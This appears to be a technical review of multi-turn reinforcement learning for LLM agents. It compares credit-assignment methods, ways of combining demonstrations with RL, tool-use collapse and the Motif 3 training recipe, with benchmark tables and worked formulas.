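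GiGPO also needs states to repeat, and in ALFWorld more than 65% of them did. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a state gives no turn-level signal if it appears only once or if all its returns are the same. To get the missing comparisons, PROVER, from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge select important states and runs new continuations from them. Another approach extracts more signal from the existing attempts by joining them into a graph. *Back to the Definition* (2026) reports that this beat GiGPO by 10.7% on ALFWorld and 17.3% on WebShop.

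#### GiGPO in other hands

Three other teams compared GiGPO with GRPO while testing their own methods: Wang and colleagues in the CAPO experiments; Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *TRACE*; and Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Credit*. Some of their tests used BrowseComp-Plus, whose hard questions require many searches of a fixed document collection, and GAIA, a set of research questions for the open web.

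| Experiment by | Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 7B | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | ALFWorld, seen rooms | 1.7B | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | ALFWorld, seen rooms | 4B | 81.4% | 88.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | WebShop | 1.7B | 36.2% | 41.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | WebShop | 4B | 44.2% | 50.0% |
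| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 4B | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Tao and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 30B | 36.4% | 33.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 8B | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | 32B | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3% | 13.3% |

GiGPO won five of the six comparisons on the household game and the shopping task, where states repeat, but only one of the five on long searches. Even on ALFWorld, the household game, the other team measured a gain of 7 points in one comparison and a loss of almost 4 in another, while the original paper reported a gain of about 13.

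GiGPO should reduce to GRPO when no states repeat, so it is odd that it can do much worse. The discount may be part of the reason, because it favours attempts that finish quickly. That suits a household game but not a question that takes 30 searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO took 6.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, and it didn't open a document containing the answer for any test question. The discount can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model also took fewer turns with GiGPO and still scored higher. Another possible cause is that Yin and colleagues grouped states by text similarity, which could put quite different situations together.

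### Rewarding each turn directly

If a developer can check individual turns, there's no need to infer their quality from the final outcome. Wei and colleagues treat each turn as a step in a decision process with its own reward. In their version of GRPO, the model tries several actions at each turn, and each action gets an advantage Iₖ relative to the alternatives at turn k. If O is the advantage for the final answer and K is the number of turns, turn k gets

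Aₖ = Iₖ + αIₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−1−k) I\_(K−1) + α^(K−k) O,

where α, between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. The last turn gets only O. Suppose a model makes a good search, with I = +1, and then gives a wrong answer, with O = −0.58. With α = 1, the search gets +0.42 and the answer gets −0.58.

Trying G actions at every turn of a K-turn task takes G^(K−1) attempts. With G = 8, a two-turn task needs 8 attempts, but a ten-turn one would need about 134 million. Wei and colleagues therefore tested this version only on two-turn tasks, where the model searches once and then answers. The model got 50.1% of trivia questions right, compared with 33.5% when the same turn rewards counted only as part of a single score for the attempt. Both versions had the same sources of reward, so this is a fairly clean test of whether crediting each turn separately helps.

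GRPO with only the outcome reward scored 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%. This looks more like a failed run than a measure of what outcome reward can do, since outcome-only GRPO reached 56.0% on the same trivia dataset in the paper's larger experiment.

PPO can use turn rewards without the extra attempts because it has a critic. The developer only has to add each reward at the end of its turn. Here a 120-billion-parameter language model judged every turn, which is a lot of compute for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The average score rose from 43.2% to 44.7%. Some of that may come from better formatting, since the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 89.5% to 99.9%, and a badly formatted answer can't count as correct. With a critic already in place, the turn rewards added little to the final scores, but they made training faster and more stable.

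#### When turn rewards mislead

Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each attempt into separate single-turn examples and training on each with its own reward. The model often earned high turn rewards while its final answers got worse. It averaged 29.3%, compared with 33.5% when the separate turns got only the outcome reward. Turn rewards can make results worse when they aren't tied to the final result.

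Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, found something similar with a different kind of check. They trained models on sessions with several user requests, each of which had a known set of correct tool calls. A request earned 1 if the model made all of those calls and 0 otherwise. Their full method gives request t the advantage

Aₜ = A\_local + 0.5 · A\_future.

The first term compares the reward for this request with the rewards from other attempts at it. The second compares the discounted rewards for later requests, but a *gate* sets these to zero if the model got the current request wrong. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on two tool-use benchmarks.

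| Training | BFCL v3, multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| Local term only | 33.8% | 27.3% |
| Local and future terms, no gate | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Full method | 37.5% | 32.4% |

Training with credit for the current request alone did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, and on τ²-bench it did no better than the untrained model. Only the full method beat GRPO, by a little over 2 points on each. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO and the full method scored about the same on BFCL (28.5% and 28.3%), but the full method did better by almost 7 points on a third benchmark, ACEBench-Agent. The full method needs no more attempts than GRPO, but someone first has to build tasks with known correct calls.

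The gate is also biased against actions outside the reference solution. Zhou and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that such an action always gets negative credit, however well the session goes afterwards. They intend this to keep lucky mistakes from earning credit, but it also punishes valid alternatives and gives the model no credit for recovering from an error later, both of which an outcome reward would accept.

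### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE gets turn-level credit from the correct answer itself. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the attempt so far, and the method records how probable that copy finds the correct answer. If a search has turned up useful evidence, the answer should become easier to predict. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the credit for a turn is

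δ = log(d\_before / d\_after).

Halving the gap earns +0.69, however large the gap is. Suppose the gap starts at 4, falls to 2 and then to 1 after two good searches, and rises to 3 when the model follows a false lead. The three turns get +0.69, +0.69 and −1.10, the same pattern as in the flight booking. Their sum, 0.29, depends only on the first and last gaps, so a model can't earn more by adding useless searches.

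A search may become useful only once the model opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, so its protection against padding is only approximate. Turns near the end also get a share of the outcome advantage. The method multiplies the result by a small weight and adds it to GRPO's advantage. Because the turn credit doesn't depend on other attempts, the model can learn from a task even when every attempt fails. This matters early in training, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts on about two-thirds of tasks, and GRPO alone provides no training signal on those.

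Tao and colleagues trained 4- and 30-billion-parameter models on search tasks with up to 60 tool calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE scored 35.6% with the smaller model and 42.6% with the larger, compared with 30.0% and 36.4% for GRPO. Averaged over that benchmark and three open-web ones, the gains were 4.5 and 5.6 points. With the larger model, however, GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also uses only the outcome, reached 39.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, 2.9 points below TRACE. All of these results come from single runs. TRACE needs extra computation to run the frozen model over each attempt, but it doesn't require new attempts or a trained critic.

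Too much turn-level credit removed the gain. The smaller model's score fell to 31.1% at the largest weight tested, and to 28.9% with the longest look-ahead, below plain GRPO. The method also needs a short answer that the developer already knows. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would transfer directly to coding tasks, where a correct patch may be long and many different patches would work. A model might also learn to list many candidate answers, since mentioning the right one could make that answer more predictable without any new evidence.

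### Letting the model say which turns mattered

Self-Credit asks the model itself. Long searches overflow the model's context, so Yin and colleagues have it periodically replace its history with a summary, and each summary must cite the few turns that were decisive. The method then compares citations across attempts at the same task. Two searches match if they returned mostly the same documents. Each cited turn gets the advantage

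Aₜ = wₜ · A,

where A is GRPO's advantage for the attempt and the weight wₜ depends on who else cited a matching turn.

| This attempt | Attempts that cited a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | At least two successes, no failures | 2.5 |
| Succeeded | At least one failure | 1 |
| Succeeded | Any other case | 1.5 |
| Failed | At least two failures, no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
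| Failed | Any other case | 1 |

The counts include the current attempt. In the group of four with one success, a turn cited only in the successful attempt gets 1.5 × 1.73, or about +2.60. A turn cited in two of the failed attempts, but not in the successful one, gets about −0.87 at the start of training. Since the weights are all positive, the method can change the size of a turn's credit but never its sign. A good search in a failed attempt therefore still gets negative credit, though it may get positive credit in another attempt that succeeds.

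On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one, gains of 12.9 and 13.7 points over GRPO. Part of each gain comes from the summaries, which GRPO didn't have. SUPO, which also summarises but gives every turn the same credit, scored 32.1% and 36.9%, so a fairer estimate of the gain from turn-level credit is 8.5 and 10.1 points. The scores are averages over three runs, but the test had only 83 questions, so ten points is about eight questions.

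The model's citations were not enough on their own. When Yin and colleagues increased the credit for cited turns in successful attempts, without comparing attempts, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below SUPO. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, it scored 26.5%, because it learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. With random citations, it scored 32.5%, about the same as SUPO, which suggests that the choice of turns matters.

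The method adds little computation to each turn beyond writing the summaries, but the trained agents take many more turns. The larger model averaged 39 turns, compared with 13 for GRPO. Longer searches alone don't explain its score, since the SUPO agent of the same size averaged 41.

Outcome reward did surprisingly well on GAIA, where plain GRPO scored 34.3%, ahead of SUPO, GiGPO and ECHO, another method that gives credit to selected turns. Only Self-Credit scored higher, at 39.2%.

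### Whether the gains grow with the number of turns

If the argument about noise is right, giving each turn its own credit should help more in tasks with more turns. Each turn in a longer task usually has a smaller effect on the outcome, and the number of attempts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many attempts to detect.

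The experiments mostly suggest that per-turn credit helps more on longer tasks, but they don't settle the question. After training on long searches, the larger Self-Credit model beat GRPO by 13.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus but by only 1.2 points on average across four benchmarks of shorter searches. It hadn't trained on those shorter benchmarks, though, so the comparison partly measures how well its skills transfer. Wang and colleagues tested CAPO on household tasks grouped by the fewest steps needed, from three to nine. CAPO matched or beat GRPO and PPO at every length, and its lead over PPO was clearest at five steps and at seven to nine. But CAPO changes both how it assigns credit and how it updates the policy, so either change could be responsible.

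In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld results, whether GiGPO helps more on longer tasks depends on how the gain is measured. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's success rate was 10.7 points higher than GRPO's on tasks with one object to move and 26.0 points higher on tasks with two, which usually take longer. But GRPO already succeeded on 85.3% of the one-object tasks, which left much less room for improvement. GiGPO had 73% fewer failures than GRPO on one-object tasks and 56% fewer on two-object tasks, so by that measure it helped less on the longer tasks. A better test would vary the length of one kind of task and keep its difficulty per turn the same, which none of these experiments did.

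### Whether the baselines had an equal chance

Most of these teams gave every method the same model, data and training settings. This avoids the most obvious unfairness, but shared settings can still suit one method better than another, and a new method usually has extra settings to tune. Tao and colleagues tested different turn-credit weights for TRACE on BrowseComp-Plus, the same benchmark on which they report its gain, and the 35.6% with the smaller model is the best result from those tests. The lowest weight tested gave 33.6%, so without tuning the weight, a developer might have seen a lead over GRPO of 3.6 points instead of 5.6.

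## How demonstrations and reinforcement learning are combined

Better credit assignment helps little if a model never completes the task. Training on demonstrations can get it to its first successes, which is one reason many developers do this before RL.

### Why RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and G the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a useful group is

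1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives. With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets a useful group on about 0.8% of tasks. At a success rate of 10%, the figure is 57%. Demonstrations that take a model from the lower rate to the higher one therefore give GRPO about 70 times as many useful groups.

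*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that methods that compare single turns, such as GiGPO, also have no differences to compare when every attempt at a problem fails, because the return from every turn is zero. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of such problems throughout training and found that a higher share correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). Some of that correlation is expected, since a weaker model will fail every attempt on more problems.

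*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reviews remedies for tasks on which all of the model's attempts fail. Developers can choose tasks differently, look for a training signal in the failed attempts, use the correct answers to revise those attempts, or bring in outside guidance. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, takes the simplest approach and replaces groups of attempts whose rewards are all the same. But according to *Selective Rollout* (2026), it does so only after the attempts have finished, so the compute has already been used. Dropping these groups also doesn't teach the model to do the tasks it always fails.

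### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and RL

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tested how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and RL in TextWorld, a text-adventure generator that lets researchers set the number of rooms, objects and steps in each quest. The budget for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 1,000 units. Each RL attempt used 1 unit and each demonstration used 10. The model trained with SFT and then PPO, only on short quests with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. The long quests in the test had twice as many rooms, objects and steps.

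| Demonstrations | RL attempts | Short quests, before RL | Short quests, after RL | Long quests, before RL | Long quests, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 17% | 54% | 1% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 72% | 51% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 85% | 53% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 95% | 29% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | – | 55% | – |

The paper recommends 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, the split that did best on long quests, but the case for it is weak. Spending the whole budget on demonstrations gave 10 points more on short quests and only 4 points less on long ones. That 4-point difference means little because long-quest scores varied erratically by much more than that. Before any RL, going from 60 to 80 demonstrations lowered success from 53% to 29%, and going to 100 raised it to 55%.

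The table gives stronger evidence for the value of the first few dozen demonstrations. Replacing 400 of the 1,000 RL attempts with 40 demonstrations raised success from 54% to 72% on short quests and from 11% to 44% on long ones. Counting each demonstration as 10 attempts is an assumption, since TextWorld provides its own solutions, but the conclusion would hold at a much higher ratio. With no demonstrations, the model needed 5,000 RL attempts to reach 88% on short quests, only 3 points more than the recommended split. Each demonstration would have to count as 77 attempts for the two approaches to use equal budgets.

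The demonstrations have to suit the task. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,553 examples from ALFWorld and then started RL in TextWorld, its performance quickly collapsed. Training on easier versions of a task can also prepare a model for harder ones. After RL on quests with eight rooms and three objects, a model completed 51% of quests with the same number of rooms but twelve objects. The untrained model completed 3% of these harder quests, and a model trained on them directly also completed 51%.

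#### The choice of algorithm and reward

The paper also compared RL algorithms without demonstrations, this time training on the same kind of quest as in the test.

| Quests and model size | Before RL | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1.5B | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| Long, 1.5B | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Short, 7B | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Long, 7B | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

PPO did best throughout, even when the model started with a success rate of only 1%. RLOO and GRPO compare attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. PPO's critic can learn from a few successes which situations are promising, and then give credit for reaching them in failed attempts. This difference may explain the small model's results on long quests, but it doesn't explain why GRPO gained only 3 points on short ones. At a success rate of 15%, about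 73% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, so something else must have held GRPO back, possibly its settings. The paper ends by recommending PPO and GRPO over RLOO, although RLOO beat GRPO in three of these four comparisons.

Partial credit also lets a model learn from failed attempts. The researchers used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. Its score rose from 4% to 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed, but only to 4.2% when the model had to pass every test to earn a reward. Rewards based on tests written by two language models raised the score to 7.2% and 9.3%. The evaluation had only 25 tasks, and the paper describes its measure for SWE-Gym as the share of tests passed, which would favour the reward based on that share.

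More frequent rewards don't always help. On simple TextWorld games, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO improved from 29% to 41% with a reward only at the end, and to 58% with a reward at almost every step, but it didn't improve with a reward about every three steps. With RLOO, it reached 35% with only the final reward and 55% with either of the more frequent rewards.

### When RL breaks a model's tool use

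RL can also destroy an ability the model already has. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from the multi-turn part of BFCL v3. Both models performed worse after training with GRPO alone than they had before it. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward dropped suddenly, and its outputs moved far from those of the starting model.

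The failure developed in stages. At first, the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of the tool-call format appeared in its replies. Finally, it produced almost nothing but the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that RL had made these control markers too probable, but that the model could still use tools.

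A second benchmark, ACEBench, supports this diagnosis. The collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored 0% when the questions used the tool-call format from training, but 24.8% when they used ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. But every version of the model scored zero on the multi-turn questions in ACEBench's format, so the test shows only that the collapsed model could still make single tool calls. It also doesn't explain why the reward made these markers more likely. Holding their probabilities fixed during RL would test the explanation more directly.

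#### Four ways to add expert data

Hao and colleagues compared several ways of adding supervision:

- **SFT first.** The model learns from correct trajectories and then trains with GRPO.
- **Mixed groups.** Correct trajectories replace some of the model's own attempts in each GRPO group.
- **Hints.** The model sees a hint while it makes an attempt, but the hint is removed from the prompt before the update.
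- **Alternating training.** GRPO alternates with SFT on the correct solutions to questions that the model failed on every attempt. The share of RL grows over time.

In a variant of alternating training, a language model also writes a review of each attempt, and the student learns to reproduce the review. The ACEBench columns in the table are for Qwen2.5.

| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
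|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 24.8% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 0% |
| SFT first, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mixed groups | 1.5% | 0% | 23.2% | 25.8% |
| Hints | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Alternating | 20.0% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| Alternating, with reviews | 25.8% | 19.5% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

Alternating training was the only approach that beat SFT on BFCL with both models, and without the reviews its lead was only about 3 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained models therefore came from supervised training. Still, alternating training uses demonstrations where they are most useful, on questions the model always fails, which give GRPO no signal.

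Mixed groups and hints both train the model on text that it would have been unlikely to write from the prompt alone. Hao and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates destabilised training. Their version of mixed groups was inspired by LUFFY but left out its special weighting of expert tokens, so the result doesn't show that LUFFY itself would fail.

Qwen3's score of zero with SFT followed by GRPO was measured after the model had collapsed. Earlier in training, the model had done much better than with GRPO alone, so a developer who tested checkpoints regularly could have stopped training before the collapse.

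On ACEBench, no trained version of Qwen2.5 beat the untrained one. SFT lowered the score to zero in the new format because it had tied the model to one way of writing tool calls. The experiments used only 300 questions and small models, so both the collapse and the narrowness may be more severe than they would be in a larger training run.

#### RL without demonstrations of the task

Tao and colleagues' search agents avoided such a collapse. They began RL without any SFT on search trajectories. The 4-billion-parameter model initially scored only 7.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and the 30-billion-parameter model 8.4%, but plain GRPO more than quadrupled both scores.

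Both models were "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which had been through extensive post-training before this experiment. They could already reason and call tools, and they sometimes found the answer. The results show that a capable model may not need demonstrations of a particular task, but they don't show that RL can do without demonstrations altogether. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent the same size as the larger model but trained differently, still did much better on the open web, scoring 43.4% on BrowseComp compared with 12.9% for the larger TRACE agent.

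### How task length and earlier data change the answer

The starting point is hard to study in public models because outsiders don't know exactly what data they were trained on. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, therefore trained small models from scratch in an artificial crafting game. The model has to make a target item from an inventory that includes useless materials. It has to make some ingredients first and remember the recipes. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, medium tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks at least 9.

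In one experiment, a model trained only on short tasks completed 90% of new short tasks but 0.4% of medium-length ones, although it had learned the individual steps. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples to its training raised its success on medium-length tasks to 45%. A small number of demonstrations of the right length can thus make a model that almost never succeeds good enough for RL to improve.

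The researchers then varied the quality of the early data. Good examples showed reasoning backwards from the target through the recipes, while poor ones showed materials being picked directly and often wrongly. Poor examples made up none, half or two-thirds of the data. Each model then trained with either GRPO or on-policy distillation, in which a perfect teacher scored the model's own attempts token by token. The table gives average success over short, medium and long test tasks.

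| Poor examples in early data | Before | GRPO on short / medium / long tasks | Distillation on short / medium / long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.4% / 79.0% / 79.2% | 77.6% / 77.9% / 78.2% |
| Half | 26.1% | 36.2% / 39.6% / 38.5% | 42.7% / 41.4% / 41.3% |
| Two-thirds | 15.2% | 22.6% / 14.9% / 13.6% | 33.6% / 34.1% / 33.8% |

Men and colleagues describe three regions. Further training is *unnecessary* when the model already plans well, *effective* when it has learned both good and poor ways to plan and training can make it use the good ones more often, and *unsupported* when a better way exists but the algorithm can't find it. For GRPO, the unsupported region begins when two-thirds of the early data are poor and the training tasks are medium or long, but distillation remained effective under those conditions.

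Much of the difference comes from the starting-policy problem. The model whose data was two-thirds poor never completed a long task before this training, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from, and in some of these runs its updates were zero at first. A teacher, by contrast, can give feedback on every token of a failed attempt.

"Unnecessary" is a misleading name for the first region, because models trained only on good examples still failed about 40% of long tasks. Men and colleagues suggest that these models lacked knowledge of particular recipes, which SFT teaches better than RL. On this view, demonstrations should supply facts and procedures, and RL should teach a model when to use the good habits it already has. The experiment's results are consistent with this, but it covers only one game, with clear rules and a perfect teacher.

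Distillation also made the model's attempts less varied. When half the early data was poor, the distilled models had higher average success than the GRPO models but completed fewer tasks at least once in eight attempts (46% to 48%, compared with 53% to 55%). This could matter to a developer who plans to run RL afterwards, because GRPO needs attempts that differ.

#### A perfect teacher that uses other recipes

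Men and colleagues tried a second teacher that completed every task but made the same items with different recipes. They trained the student on medium tasks in only one of the game's three settings. The student's success rate on those tasks fell from 13.0% to 6.1%, whereas the teacher with matching recipes raised it to 42.2%. The mismatched teacher did improve the student in the other two settings, probably because the student picked up the teacher's general way of planning there without losing the recipes it knew.

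A teacher's own success rate therefore isn't enough to predict whether the teacher will help. The result fits the warning in *SAGE-OPD* about penalising valid routes that the teacher wouldn't take.

### Approximating RL with weighted examples

Alternating SFT and RL still requires new attempts throughout training. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead collects all the attempts before training, from a fixed copy of the starting model. It then uses ordinary supervised training, but gives attempts with higher returns more weight.

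Like REFUEL, DRIFT balances higher returns against staying close to an earlier model. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best distribution over whole trajectories is

p\*(τ) = p\_start(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on samples from the starting model, each weighted by exp(R(τ)/β)/Z, aims at the same distribution.

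Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, one succeeds with a return of 1, and β is 0.5. The success gets a weight of about 2.8 and each failure about 0.4. A smaller β moves the method towards filtered cloning, while a very large one gives every attempt nearly the same weight. If all four fail, each gets a weight of 1, apart from a penalty for repeating answers, and the model has little to learn from. DRIFT avoids collecting new attempts but still needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

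The equivalence with RL is exact only if the model can represent the best distribution, and a finite batch of attempts may miss rare but useful strategies. Mu and colleagues also depart from the theory by training only on the final turn of each attempt. This suits their tasks, in which a model answers a question and tries again when it is told it was wrong. Every turn before a success is therefore a wrong answer. In a shopping task, training only on the final turn would discard the search that found the right product.

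In the reported results, DRIFT matched or beat multi-turn RL on mathematics and general reasoning. These tasks are one-step recoverable, meaning that a model can still reach a correct answer in a single turn after earlier mistakes. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents whose early actions determine what they can do later.

### A full recipe: Motif 3

Large developers often combine several of these methods. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this for a model with 314 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active for each token.

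The developers first trained a preliminary model and looked for decisions that often went wrong in its failed attempts. They generated related cases with corrected actions, much as DAgger does, and added them to complete trajectories and other training examples. Then they started again from the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on all of this data.

They trained seven specialist teachers from this fine-tuned model. They used GRPO for six of them, covering areas such as mathematics, professional work and using a computer terminal. For the seventh, which specialised in software engineering, they used filtered behaviour cloning, meaning SFT on model-generated attempts whose code changes passed the tests.

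The terminal specialist had up to 100 turns or one hour per task and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the specialist in professional work, such as spreadsheets and reports, a language model compared each result with a reference, showing the pair in both orders to reduce bias. Both specialists learned from long tasks with a reward only at the end, but they started from a model that had already learned from full trajectories.

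Before RL, the developers ran each task four to eight times and removed those the model never solved or solved too consistently. This saves computation but also removes some tasks the model could have learned. With four attempts, a task the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of being dropped.

Finally, the fine-tuned model generated its own attempts, and the specialist for each area scored the tokens. This stage used no rewards from the environment. The specialists had all started from the same model as the student, which may have helped avoid the kind of mismatch that Men and colleagues found between teachers and students with different training recipes.

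Other developers arrange the stages differently, according to a summary by Men and colleagues. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 are also made by training specialists and distilling them into one model. GLM-5 goes through several rounds of RL and is then trained with its own earlier versions as teachers, to recover abilities it lost along the way. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a distillation stage in the middle of its training, followed by more RL.

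Motif 3 fixed 76.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues and completed 74.9% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal. These results show that the combination works, but not how much SFT, RL or distillation contributed, because Motif Technologies doesn't report how the model would have scored without each stage. The developers trained the software specialist by imitation, even though they had a working RL system and tests that could provide a reward.

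## What multi-turn reinforcement learning changes in a model's behaviour

A benchmark score shows how many tasks an agent completes but not how training changed its behaviour. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the turn-by-turn behaviour of small Qwen3 models before and after multi-turn RL. The trained models were better at recovering from mistakes but no better at choosing an ordinary next action. Their advantage also depended on having plenty of turns.

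### Counting attempts and turns

The study measures success with Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may take at most T turns. The measure comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. To estimate it, they run n attempts with a limit of T turns, count the c successes, and compute

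Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the n include a success.

Varying K, the number of attempts allowed per task, separates what a model can do from how reliably it does it. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 50% with one attempt. With eight attempts, where one success is enough, the first still scores 50% but the second scores 99.6%.

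The number of turns an agent is allowed matters because some tasks can't be done in a few turns. To look up the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to find out who the director is. An agent limited to one search per attempt could find the director but would have to guess the nationality, however many attempts it had.

Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and another with SFT, using the same 200 search questions. They tested both on 100 new questions of the film-director kind, with up to five searches per attempt.

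| Model | Success on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 77% |
| SFT | 27.4% | 73% |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 81% |

GRPO made the model slightly less reliable on a single attempt, but it solved more questions when given 64 attempts. The SFT model tried only about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 before training and 46 after GRPO, so extra attempts helped it less.

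Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the agent to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but their evidence is thin. The GRPO model solved five questions that the original model never did and failed one that the original had solved, and a version saved 150 training steps earlier solved only 78 questions. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question fails all 64 attempts about half the time, so it may be able to solve a question even if it has no successes.

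The difference from SFT is clearer, as the GRPO model solved nine questions that only it could solve, while the SFT model solved one. But the SFT demonstrations followed a template that searched for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, so they are a poor substitute for a competent expert's demonstrations. On easier questions, where the two searches don't depend on each other, the SFT model had the highest success rate on a single attempt (39.8%, against 27.8% for GRPO).

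Zhu and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for RL across four tasks: writing programs, calling tools in BFCL, querying databases in InterCode-SQL, and FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The trained models continued to outperform the original models as K rose to 128.

### Ordinary turns and turns after a mistake

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better choices on each turn explained this. They took states from the middle of attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, half from before RL and half from after it, and had each version propose 16 next actions in every state. Using the same states for both versions removes the effect of covariate shift.

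They did this on the two tasks where they could score a single action reliably. FrozenLake is simple enough that they could compute Q\*, the return from an action if every later move is perfect. In the coding task, the model submits a program on each turn and sees the test results, so the score was the share of tests the program passed. They repeated the comparison in states just after an injected error, then let both versions continue from those states.

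| Measure | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an error where the RL model's actions were better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from the same errors, before RL | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from the same errors, after RL | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The reversal between the first two rows is the best evidence that training improved recovery in particular. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because a model that completes more tasks overall would probably also finish more often from ordinary states.

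The injected errors were artificial. In FrozenLake, they were random moves away from the goal, and in coding, a smaller model edited the program until it passed fewer tests. A further test on BFCL used 191 real failed tool calls, taken about equally from the original model and the RL model. The RL model corrected 41.4% of them on its next turn, and the original corrected 27.2%.

A model can make more mistakes and still complete more tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 correct turns. Before training, a model makes a mistake on 10% of turns and repairs half of them. After training, it makes a mistake on 12% of turns but repairs 90%. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt and there is time for every repair, the success rates are

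before: (1 − 0.10 × 0.5)²⁰ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

after: (1 − 0.12 × 0.1)²⁰ = 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how RL could more than double success while making ordinary turns slightly worse.

The measured decline on ordinary turns may also overstate the harm. Q\* scores an action by assuming perfect play afterwards, whereas RL rewards what works for the model as it is. If a short route has little room for error and a longer one has more, Q\* scores the short route higher, even for a model that usually fails on it. Similarly, a program that passes fewer tests may reveal more about the bug. Many states also aren't critical, so a slightly worse choice there does little harm.

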